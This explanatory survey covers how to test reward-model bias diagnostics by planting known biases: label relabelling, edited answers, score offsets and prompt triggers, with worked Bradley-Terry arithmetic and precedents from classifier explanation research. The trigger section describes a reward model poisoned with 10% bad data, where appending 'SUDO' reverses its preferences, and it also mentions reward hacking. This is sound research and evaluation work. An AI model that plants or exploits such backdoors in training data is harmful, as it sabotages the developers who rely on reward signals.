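# Testing bias diagnostics on reward models with planted biases

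## Why a bias diagnostic needs a reward model whose bias is known

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Developers use reward models when they cannot write down a rule for quality but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual setting, the developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons and then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. If something irrelevant also raises the score, such as a stock opening phrase, the language model can learn to add that phrase.

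A bias diagnostic is any method that estimates or discovers which features of an answer affect its reward model score. Researchers have proposed many diagnostics, but nobody has a full list of an ordinary reward model's biases to check their findings against. One way to test a diagnostic is to deliberately plant a known bias in a reward model and see whether the diagnostic finds it.

### How a reward model learns its scores

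The training data are preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two answers, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". The labels may come from paid annotators, from upvotes on a website or from another AI system. To turn labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A, it reads

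P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the sigmoid gives an 82% chance that A is the chosen answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, as He, Wu and colleagues set out in *RewardExplainer* (2026). In the example, this loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, so a label that contradicts the current scores changes the model much more than one that agrees with them.

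The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a single score means nothing by itself and a diagnostic has to compare answers. The loss also contains no term for the reason behind a label. It falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whichever feature the model used to tell the two apart.

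### Length as an example

In 14 common preference datasets, the chosen answers are generally longer than the rejected ones, according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer was chosen in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (open questions, human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, labels from upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogues, automatically generated labels).

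A reward model that registers only which answer is longer would minimise its loss on the RLCD pairs by giving the longer answer a bonus of about 0.54, because the longer answer is preferred in about 63% of pairs and sigmoid(0.54) is about 0.63. The bonus would be the same if the annotators had chosen those answers for their accuracy and the answers had only happened to be longer.

Real reward models have more information to use, and the size of the length imbalance in their training data is a poor guide to how much they rely on length. Singhal and colleagues took sets of eight answers to the same prompt and correlated length with score. The average correlation was 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT, the dataset with the mildest imbalance. When they followed individual pairs through training, they found that the reward model scored the two answers in most pairs about equally. Its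 confident rankings, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Balancing the data by length did not solve the problem either. On WebGPT it reduced the correlation to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

When a feature goes with the chosen label without making an answer better, the correlation is spurious. A reward model that learns such a correlation from ordinary training has a natural bias. Length is hard to classify as spurious because a longer answer may well be more informative. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same preference comparisons, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

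Some reward models favour shorter answers, the reverse of the familiar length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). All five showed a length effect. An older model rewarded the padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised it, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

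Reward models pick up other features from their training data in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also edited answers to exaggerate five features, including jargon and vagueness. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

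### Three families of diagnostics

Counterfactual methods compare a reward model's scores for two versions of an answer, called a counterfactual pair, that are meant to differ in only one feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines a feature's bias strength as the score of the answer with the feature minus the score of the answer without it, averaged over many prompts and pairs. But a language model usually writes the edited version, and it may change other features too. When told to make a review more negative, for example, it may also correct the spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites every answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites so that side effects common to both cancel out.

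Regression methods start with a list of features, measure each one in many answers, and use the features to predict the scores or preference labels. Each feature's coefficient is its estimated weight. *Dataset Featurization* (2025), for example, gives "is longer and more detailed" a coefficient of 0.170 in the preference dataset SHP, compared with 0.217 for "conveys surprise or unexpectedness". LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, includes differences in length, headers and lists in a Bradley–Terry regression on visitors' votes, to separate the effect of style from the strength of the competing language models. For a reward model, Lamparth and colleagues write the coefficients as g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr], where Φ is the column of feature values and E is the average over an evaluation set. They stress that g depends on the reward model, the feature list and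 the evaluation set, so a different set of answers can give different coefficients for the same reward model.

Discovery methods start without a list of candidate features. In the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, a language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features in plain words. The pipeline tests these proposals on counterfactual pairs, keeps the most promising and prompts for variations on them. He and colleagues train a model to propose features from one higher-scoring and one lower-scoring answer. They count a proposal as confirmed if adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, get their candidates from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break text representations into many separate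 features.

### Why nobody can mark the results

The simplest diagnostic compares the average score of answers that have a feature with the average score of those that lack it. Reber and colleagues point out that if the negative reviews in an evaluation set also contain more typos, this comparison will show an effect of sentiment even on a reward model that is insensitive to sentiment. They ran the double rewrite on published reward models and found that the estimated effects of length shrank greatly, which suggests that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

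Fein and colleagues, using mathematics answers, still found length effects in every model they tried. But their padded answers came from a single rewrite, the kind of edit that Reber and colleagues distrust. The two results are compatible if the length effect is real but smaller than people had thought, which seems the most likely explanation. Nobody can confirm this on these models, because the true size of the effect is unknown.

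Negative findings are just as hard to interpret. The trained explainers of He and colleagues proposed features that passed both the adding and the removing test 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. When a feature fails, the reward model may ignore it, or the rewriter may have botched the edit. Significance tests help only partly. Wang and colleagues tighten their threshold according to the number of candidates, which guards against flukes but not against a rewriter that corrects typos every time, since a consistent side effect also yields a small p-value.

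If a reward model's biases are not known in advance, we cannot count the ones a diagnostic misses. Wang and colleagues found biases in 7 of the 20 prompt topics they searched and expect that more exist. Without the total, they cannot calculate what share they found.

The training data cannot provide the total, because a correlation in the data need not end up in the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows this with text classifiers. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the label "contradiction", but we cannot tell from this figure alone whether a classifier trained on the dataset uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten correlated features with counterfactual edits and confirmed nine in BERT and six in RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. Researchers in causal machine learning more generally face the same obstacle.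 As *Position* (2025) notes, they often cannot observe the true effects they need to check a method, so they use synthetic data instead.

### What a planted bias makes countable

Planting a bias in a reward model gives the experimenter a known answer to check the diagnostic against. The experimenter picks a marker, such as a fixed opening phrase, and makes the reward model favour it, either by corrupting preference labels before training or by adding a fixed amount to the score whenever the marker is present. The planted bias may or may not resemble a natural one, but the test only requires that the experimenter knows it is there. Every feature the diagnostic considers then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was planted and whether the diagnostic flags it.

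| | Feature moves the score | Feature has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reports it | hit | false alarm |
| Diagnostic does not report it | miss | correct omission |

The recovery rate, also called recall, is the share of planted biases that the diagnostic reports: hits / (hits + misses). The false-positive rate is the share of features with no effect that it reports as biases: false alarms / (false alarms + correct omissions). Precision is the share of its reports that are correct: hits / (hits + false alarms).

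A diagnostic can have a high recovery rate and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose an experimenter plants 10 biases alongside 200 features that have no effect, and a diagnostic reports 8 of the planted biases and 10 of the other features. The recovery rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is only 5%, but precision is 8/18, or 44%, so more than half of the reported biases do not exist. Discovery methods are especially prone to this problem because they screen many candidates. The pipeline of Wang and colleagues starts with roughly 250.

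The right-hand column of the table is harder to fill in than the left, because planting a bias establishes that one feature has an effect but nothing about the others. The doctored reward model still has whatever natural biases it got from its ordinary training data. If the diagnostic reports a bias toward bold text, that could be a false alarm or a real bias that nobody planted. Part of the remedy is a control reward model trained in the same way but without the planted bias. If the diagnostic reports the marker only in the doctored model, the planting explains the report, but if it reports the marker in both models, the experimenter cannot count that as recovering the planted bias. To measure the false-positive rate, the experimenter also needs features that almost certainly have no effect, and has to choose or construct them as carefully as the marker.

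### Estimating a named effect and discovering an unnamed one

Estimating a bias and discovering one are different abilities, and a diagnostic needs a separate test for each. In an estimation test, the experimenter names the marker and judges the method by how far its estimate of the marker's effect is from the true effect. In a discovery test, the experimenter withholds the name, looks for the marker in the method's output, and judges the method by its recovery rate and precision.

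A method that measures suspected biases well can be useless for finding new ones. RATE needs an instruction that describes the feature to rewrite, so it cannot find a feature that nobody suspected, however accurate its estimates are. Wang and colleagues did find one: Skywork-V2-8B, then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between the words. Their pipeline found this partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, which prompted the candidate feature "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". That feature lowered the score by 0.40, but after two rounds of variation the pipeline arrived at extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91. Someone choosing features for a regression would probably not think to include triple spaces, and without the typo the pipeline might have missed them too.

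For estimation, the experimenter has to specify which prompts and answers the true effect is averaged over, because the effect can vary between them. Wang and colleagues found that list formatting raised the scores Skywork-V2-8B gave on how-to requests but not on a broad mixture of prompts. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it.

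When a diagnostic is tested on discovering a planted bias, someone has to decide whether the description it produces matches that bias. On questions about invented events, the pipeline reported that the reward model favoured a brief quotation attributed to an official or agency. Wang and colleagues also tested a broader description that they had written themselves, hallucinated details of any kind, and measured a bias strength of 2.52. If someone had planted the broader bias, a strict grader would count the pipeline's narrower description as a miss, while a lenient grader would count it as a hit.

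The choice of what to plant can also skew the test. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of causal methods for text, warns that researchers who build their own partly synthetic tests may unintentionally pick cases that their method will recover. It proposes a competition in which one group builds the data and other groups run their methods without knowing how it was made. This separation matters most for discovery, where a researcher who knows the marker can give it away through the prompts they choose or the wording of their instructions to the language model.

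## Planted artefacts as tests of explanation methods for classifiers, 2020 to 2022

Researchers planted biases in classifiers to test explanation methods before they planted biases in reward models. A classifier assigns each input to a class, such as "dog" or "bird", and an explanation method tries to show what led to that assignment. Explanation methods are used partly to catch shortcuts. For example, a network that reads X-rays might recognise a hospital's tag instead of the disease. On ordinary data nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers added an artificial cue to the examples of one class, trained a classifier on the altered data and checked whether the explanation pointed to the cue.

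### Planted backgrounds and watermarks

Yang and Kim (2019) ran a forerunner of these tests in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene. Each kind of object appeared in each kind of scene, so the same 100,000 pictures could train one classifier to identify objects and another to identify scenes.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a bias by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier labelled 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present, so it had learned to use the background. They then ran 15 feature attribution methods, which score the importance of each part of an input and, for images, show the scores as a heat map. The maps closely resembled those for the same backgrounds without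 an animal, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. In a study with 54 participants, most of those who saw the biased model noticed that the map highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended selling the model.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in this design. A classifier trained on the bird and dog pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone. The 97% therefore showed that the classifier could use the background but not that it ignored the animal, so a heat map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

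To fix this, they randomly flipped some labels before adding the cue, keeping each label with probability r. A two-class model that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the original picture gives no information about the label, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

Zhou and colleagues planted five artefacts in photographs of similar bird species: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. Of 100 classifiers, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these 70, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the region that the artefact could occupy. SHAP, which divides credit among features by a rule from game theory, did best of the five methods they tried. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map.

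The methods did no better on artefacts that people would struggle to see. SHAP found watermarks more easily in larger type, while the other methods showed no consistent trend with visibility. This limits how useful heat maps are, since people need the most help with artefacts they would overlook. The maps also tended to do worse when the classifier relied on the absence of a watermark, because there was nothing in the picture to highlight.

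A test on text showed an even clearer failure. The team assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Attention weights set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text, and researchers often treat them as a measure of importance. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

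### Planted words and the ranking of methods

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, asked which attribution method a developer should choose for text. They planted three shortcuts made of invented tokens:

- a single token that determines the label;
- a token that determines the label only if a second token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

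The researchers added examples containing a planted shortcut to three ordinary datasets, making each 20% larger. For each dataset, they trained one classifier on the original data and another on the mixture. On a test set where only the shortcut predicted the label, every classifier trained on a mixture scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary test examples barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the shortcut.

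The measure was precision, the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, using the top one token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives results on SST2, a dataset of short film reviews, for an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence) and BERT (a transformer).

| Method | Classifier | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
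|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient size | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient size measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a token's representation, and gradient × input multiplies that response by the representation itself. LIME deletes or masks random sets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the results. Gradient size is the best of the three for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. For the LSTM, gradient × input does better than LIME on ordered pairs and worse on tokens in context. Results also depend on the task. With the single-token shortcut, gradient size on the LSTM had a precision of 1.00 on long film reviews and 0.37 on Wikipedia comments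 labelled for toxicity.

Small choices within a method had equally large effects. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its overall size, reduced precision on the single-token shortcut in SST2 from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the average, found planted tokens only 12–13% of the time. Each figure from Bastings and colleagues comes from a single training run, so small gaps in the table may be noise, but the gap between 0.29 and 1.00 is unlikely to be. A developer cannot assume that a method validated on one model and one shortcut will work on others.

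### Cues that the tester does not know

In all these experiments the researchers knew where the cue was and checked whether the explanation covered it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether someone without that knowledge would discover the problem. Their three tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each task.

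To verify that a classifier used the cue, the researchers took inputs that it did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue and measured the share that moved into that class, which they called the spurious score. A model counted as doctored if its score for a cue was above 0.85, and as clean only if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

The tests covered three kinds of explanation. The feature attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The concept activation method was TCAV, in which the user supplies example images of a concept, such as the wrist, and measures how strongly a class score responds to it. The training-point ranking method was influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the model's loss on a given test example.

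Three measures compared the explanations. Known-signal detection is the similarity between the doctored model's explanation of an input with the cue and an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. Cause for concern compares the doctored and clean models on inputs without the cue, so a high value means that the doctored model looks normal. False alarm compares the two models on inputs with the cue, and a high value means that the clean model looks doctored. For heat maps on the bone-age task, the similarities were:

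| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

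All four methods highlighted the tag moderately well or better, and all four missed the blur even though the researchers knew where to look. The methods also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. On dog breeds, plain gradient maps from clean models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal "only the tag" map, slightly above the 0.71 for doctored models. A tester who suspected the tag would have found apparent confirmation in both clean and doctored models.

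TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, the results for doctored and clean models did not differ significantly. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the test image had a tag. But in doctored models a larger share of the top-ranked images also came from the correct class, which a tester unaware of the cue could take as a sign that the model was sound.

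The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 5. They told half the groups about possible spurious signals. Uninformed participants gave the doctored model a median of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. They gave the clean model a median of 4 with SmoothGrad or TCAV, so those explanations may have raised some doubt about the doctored model, but no uninformed group clearly rejected it. Among informed participants, only those shown TCAV explanations clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. About half of all participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

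### Why knowledge of the cue helps

Each method leaves part of the search to its user. A heat map can highlight a hospital tag only if the user picks an image that has one and asks about the class the tag predicts. TCAV tests only the concepts the user thinks of. Influence functions need a tagged test image, and the user must then notice the tags in the top-ranked training images. Someone who already knows the cue can easily make the right choices, so a test that supplies the cue credits the method for the user's choices.

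Heat maps are also harder to interpret when the reader has no particular artefact in mind. They show where a model is sensitive but not what it responds to, so a highlighted background does not reveal whether the model is responding to blur or to something else there. Blank areas do not rule out an artefact either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a feature can receive zero attribution even though changing it would change the output.

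Adebayo and colleagues also examined ACE, which automates the choice of concepts by cutting images into segments and treating recurring segments as candidates. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur, so the later stages usually could not find the cue.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that the similarity measures have no baseline. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, against 1.000 for an ideal method. They instead trained 100 doctored and 100 clean models for each cue, then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart using their explanations. On one dataset of simple shapes, this classifier was 98.4% to 100% accurate using heat maps, even when the image had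 no cue and came from an unaffected class, where a person could see nothing unusual.

This shows that the explanations contain traces of the cue, but it does little to show that anyone could use them to find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the cue it was meant to detect, and a developer with one suspect model has no such collection.

More recent work has had some success naming cues without a list. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Their pipeline extracted the moments that influenced the classifier, had six audio-language models describe them and kept the concepts that at least three agreed on. It named three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned.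 For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound".

### Design rules for reward models

The audio study also shows why experimenters must verify that the model uses the cue. Bolaños and colleagues had paired dogs with ticking clocks, but removing the clocks did not significantly change the classifier's performance. The pipeline correctly reported no clock, but without this check the result would have counted as a miss. The same mistake is possible with corrupted preference labels, since a reward model may not learn the marker. Searching the data alone, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2, does not show whether a model uses the cue.

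A reward model has no class for the marker to flip, so the natural replacement for this check is the average change in score when the experimenter adds the marker. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a marker worth 1 point raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73% against an equal rival, but only from 12% to 27% against a rival that leads by 2 points. Counting changed rankings would understate the bias on lopsided pairs. Score units also differ between reward models, so a cutoff like 0.85 does not transfer. Experimenters need to compare the effect with the usual spread of scores.

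Label scrambling can also be applied to reward models. An experimenter can randomise which answer is labelled "chosen" and add the marker to that answer, but a reward model trained only on such pairs learns nothing about quality. Scrambling only some of the labels preserves more of the ordinary task but makes it less certain what the model uses.

Experimenters can use the clean control as it is or add decoys to it. Zhou and colleagues added decoys in a second experiment on beer reviews, where the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. Models that select a few words and classify from those alone sometimes selected the random articles. A reward-model experimenter can similarly place a second marker at random in chosen and rejected answers and count how often a diagnostic reports it.

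Experimenters can vary the cue just as easily in text, and the results for blur and for ordered pairs suggest including markers that are diffuse or depend on context, as well as fixed phrases. Because a reward model outputs a score, they can also vary the strength of the planted bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases by quantity, such as the number of characters or exclamation marks, and a planted bias can likewise grow with the amount of the marker. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a precedent in image classifiers trained with a coloured patch on a growing share of dog pictures, where the attribution to the patch rose with that share. With a reward model, experimenters can also compare the estimated effect with the true one in points.

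Hiding the planted marker from the tester matters at least as much for reward models, where the tester is often a language model that proposes biases in words. Leaving the marker out of its instructions is not enough if the marker is familiar. A language model trained on text about length bias can propose "longer answers" without using the scores, and would propose it for the clean control too.

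## Planting a bias in a reward model, 2024 to 2026

An experimenter can make a reward model favour a marker in four ways: add the marker to chosen answers, relabel pairs so that the marked answer wins, place a trigger in the prompt, or add a fixed bonus to a trained model's score. The methods differ in how strong a bias they produce, whether anyone can know its true size, and what kind of natural bias they resemble. Most researchers who have planted biases wanted to test a fix for spurious correlations or demonstrate an attack, and few have used the models to test diagnostics.

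### Four ways to plant a bias

The easiest way to plant a bias is to edit the answers and leave the labels unchanged. The experimenter adds a phrase to the start of some of the preferred answers and trains the reward model as usual. The phrase then correlates with being preferred, even though the labels still mark the better answer in every pair. This imitates a dataset in which the better answers share an irrelevant feature, for example because many came from one language model that tends to open with the same phrase. It does not imitate biased annotators, since no annotator preferred the phrase.

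Relabelling imitates biased annotators. The experimenter takes pairs in which only one answer has the marker and changes some labels so that the marked answer wins, whatever its quality. The marker can be a property that answers already have, so the experimenter doesn't need to edit any text. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this method to make two datasets of 15,000 pairs each. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in the other to favour answers that language models had rated as sycophantic. But relabelling makes some labels wrong, so the reward model may also become a worse judge of quality.

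A trigger is part of the prompt, which both answers share. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so a trigger has an effect only if it changes how the model compares the two answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a reward model that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had trained on data with 10% poisoned examples. Adding the token "SUDO" to the end of the prompt can reverse that model's preference. Such a trigger imitates sabotage and, more loosely, a natural bias that appears only on some prompts, such as the preference for lists on how-to requests. A diagnostic that edits only answers will miss the trigger unless its prompts already contain it.

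The score offset needs no training. If b(y) is 1 when answer y has the marker and 0 otherwise, the doctored score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + α · b(y),

where x is the prompt and α is the size of the bonus. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to an AI judge that grades answers against a rubric, and Wang and colleagues used injected biases to check the recall of their discovery pipeline.

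With an offset, the experimenter knows the true effect exactly if b comes from a simple text match. The effect is less certain in the rubric study, where a second AI judge checks for the feature. If such a judge flagged 90% of the answers that have the feature and 5% of those that lack it, the feature's average effect would be 0.85α instead of α.

An offset does not imitate how a reward model learns a bias. A model trained on a phrase may also reward similar phrases, or reward the phrase only in some contexts. An offset also leaves the inside of the network unchanged, so it cannot test a diagnostic that uses the network's internal activations.

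### How relabelled pairs turn into points

Suppose that the two answers in every pair are equally good and only one has the marker. Unbiased labels would be coin flips, and the marked answer would win half the time. The experimenter now picks a fraction ρ of the pairs at random and labels the marked answer "chosen" in all of them. The marked answer wins all of these pairs and half of the rest, so its chance of winning is

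p = ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2.

A reward model can fit these labels only by giving the marker a bonus, w. The average loss is −p ln sigmoid(w) − (1 − p) ln sigmoid(−w), and its slope is sigmoid(w) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where sigmoid(w) = p, which gives

w = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)).

| Fraction relabelled, ρ | Labels that actually change | Marked answer wins | Fitted weight, w |
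|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 90% | 2.20 |

Only half of the relabelled pairs change, because the marked answer had already won the other half.

The formula can also be used to find the ρ that would produce an imbalance seen in real data. The 65.5% preference for list formatting that Bharadwaj and colleagues found corresponds to ρ = 0.31 and a weight of 0.64, and the 55.7% preference for longer answers in WebGPT corresponds to ρ = 0.11 and a weight of 0.23. A marker planted at ρ = 0.8 is much easier for a diagnostic to detect than either of these preferences.

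Pairs in which both answers have the marker, or neither does, don't affect w, because the bonus cancels. Adding ordinary data therefore leaves the ideal weight unchanged, but the result is unreliable if few pairs differ in the marker. With n pairs that differ, the standard error of w is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)). At ρ = 0.2 this is 0.06 for 1,000 pairs and 0.20 for 100. With 100 pairs, the experimenter could by chance end up with almost no bias or with twice the intended bias. A large network trained for one pass over the data may also fall short of the ideal weight if the marker is rare.

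Real answers differ in quality, and then random relabelling no longer amounts to a constant bonus. Let d be the marked answer's lead in points before relabelling. Its chance of winning becomes ρ + (1 − ρ) · sigmoid(d). Take ρ = 0.2:

- If the marked answer trails by 3 points, its chance rises from 5% to 24%, which corresponds to a bonus of 1.84.
- If the answers are equal, the bonus is 0.41, as before.
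- If the marked answer leads by 3 points, its chance rises from 95% to 96%, which corresponds to a bonus of only 0.23.

A model with a single weight for the marker can only fit one compromise bonus for all answers, while a flexible network can learn to give worse answers a larger bonus. An experimenter who wants a constant bonus can instead label the marked answer the winner with probability sigmoid(d + w). This requires trustworthy scores for the original answers. Without them, the table above gives the true effect only for pairs of roughly equal quality.

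### Markers that never lose

When the experimenter adds a phrase only to chosen answers, the answer with the phrase is the chosen one in every pair where only one answer has it, even if the phrase is rare. In the formula above, ρ is then 1 and the weight is infinite, because a larger bonus for the phrase always fits the labels better. The loss on a marked pair is 0.127 when the bonus is 2 points, 0.0067 at 5 points and 0.000045 at 10.

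In practice the weight depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large weights. Under plain gradient descent, a weight that is already large grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 points. With a penalty of λw²/2, the best weight satisfies

f · sigmoid(−w) = λw,

where f is the share of training pairs that contain the marker. If f is 0.1, a λ of 0.01 gives a weight of 1.63 and a λ of 0.001 gives 3.36. Rarity matters here too: with λ at 0.001, reducing f to 0.01 brings the weight back down to 1.63. A few counterexamples also make a large difference. If the phrase turns up in one rejected answer for every 1,000 chosen ones, the optimum without any penalty is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

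Two teams could therefore plant the same phrase in the same data and get biases of different strengths. Neither could calculate the strength in advance, so each would have to measure it on its own trained model.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) planted spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data for three kinds of task: arithmetic problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. In one family of patterns, the affected chosen answers all contained an unnecessary word or date and the rejected answers never did. Such a pattern is more common at 90% than at 10%, but it predicts the label perfectly at both levels. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about unreliable patterns, such as one that is right only 60% or 90% of the time.

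Shuieh and colleagues also trained no reward models. They trained 162 language models, covering three sizes, nine datasets, three training methods and two contamination levels, and measured accuracy on the task. More contamination reduced accuracy in some settings and left it unchanged or slightly higher in others. On most of the document questions, ordinary fine-tuning reached accuracies of about 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for the two methods that learn from preferences. The preference methods did better on arithmetic. These accuracy figures do not measure the strength of the planted preferences.

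The same arithmetic applies in reverse to removing a bias. After their explainer identified possible biases in a reward model, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write the suspected bias into the rejected answers and left the chosen answers unchanged. Because the answer with the added feature is always the rejected one, training on these pairs alone would lower the feature's weight without limit. The team found that adding the pairs improved results on two tests of bias and largely preserved general accuracy. Adding too many, though, could plant the opposite bias.

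### Measuring a planted bias through selection and training

Many experiments have measured planted biases only by their effects on which answers a reward model selects, or on what a language model writes after training on the reward model's scores. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, measured the effect on which answers were selected. They used a training set of about 700,000 preference pairs and put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of each chosen answer with probability 0.1. They then trained an ordinary reward model and a "robust reward model" that used their proposed remedy.

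The remedy adds training pairs that include answers taken from other prompts. An on-topic answer is labeled better than an answer from another prompt, and two answers from other prompts are labeled a tie. Some of the answers from other prompts won their original pairs and contain the planted phrase, but they now lose to on-topic answers. For every 100 original pairs, the full expanded set would have about 48 pairs with the phrase only in the winning answer and about 38 with it only in the losing answer, so the phrase would no longer predict the label perfectly. The team trained on a filtered part of this set, mainly examples that an ordinary reward model got wrong.

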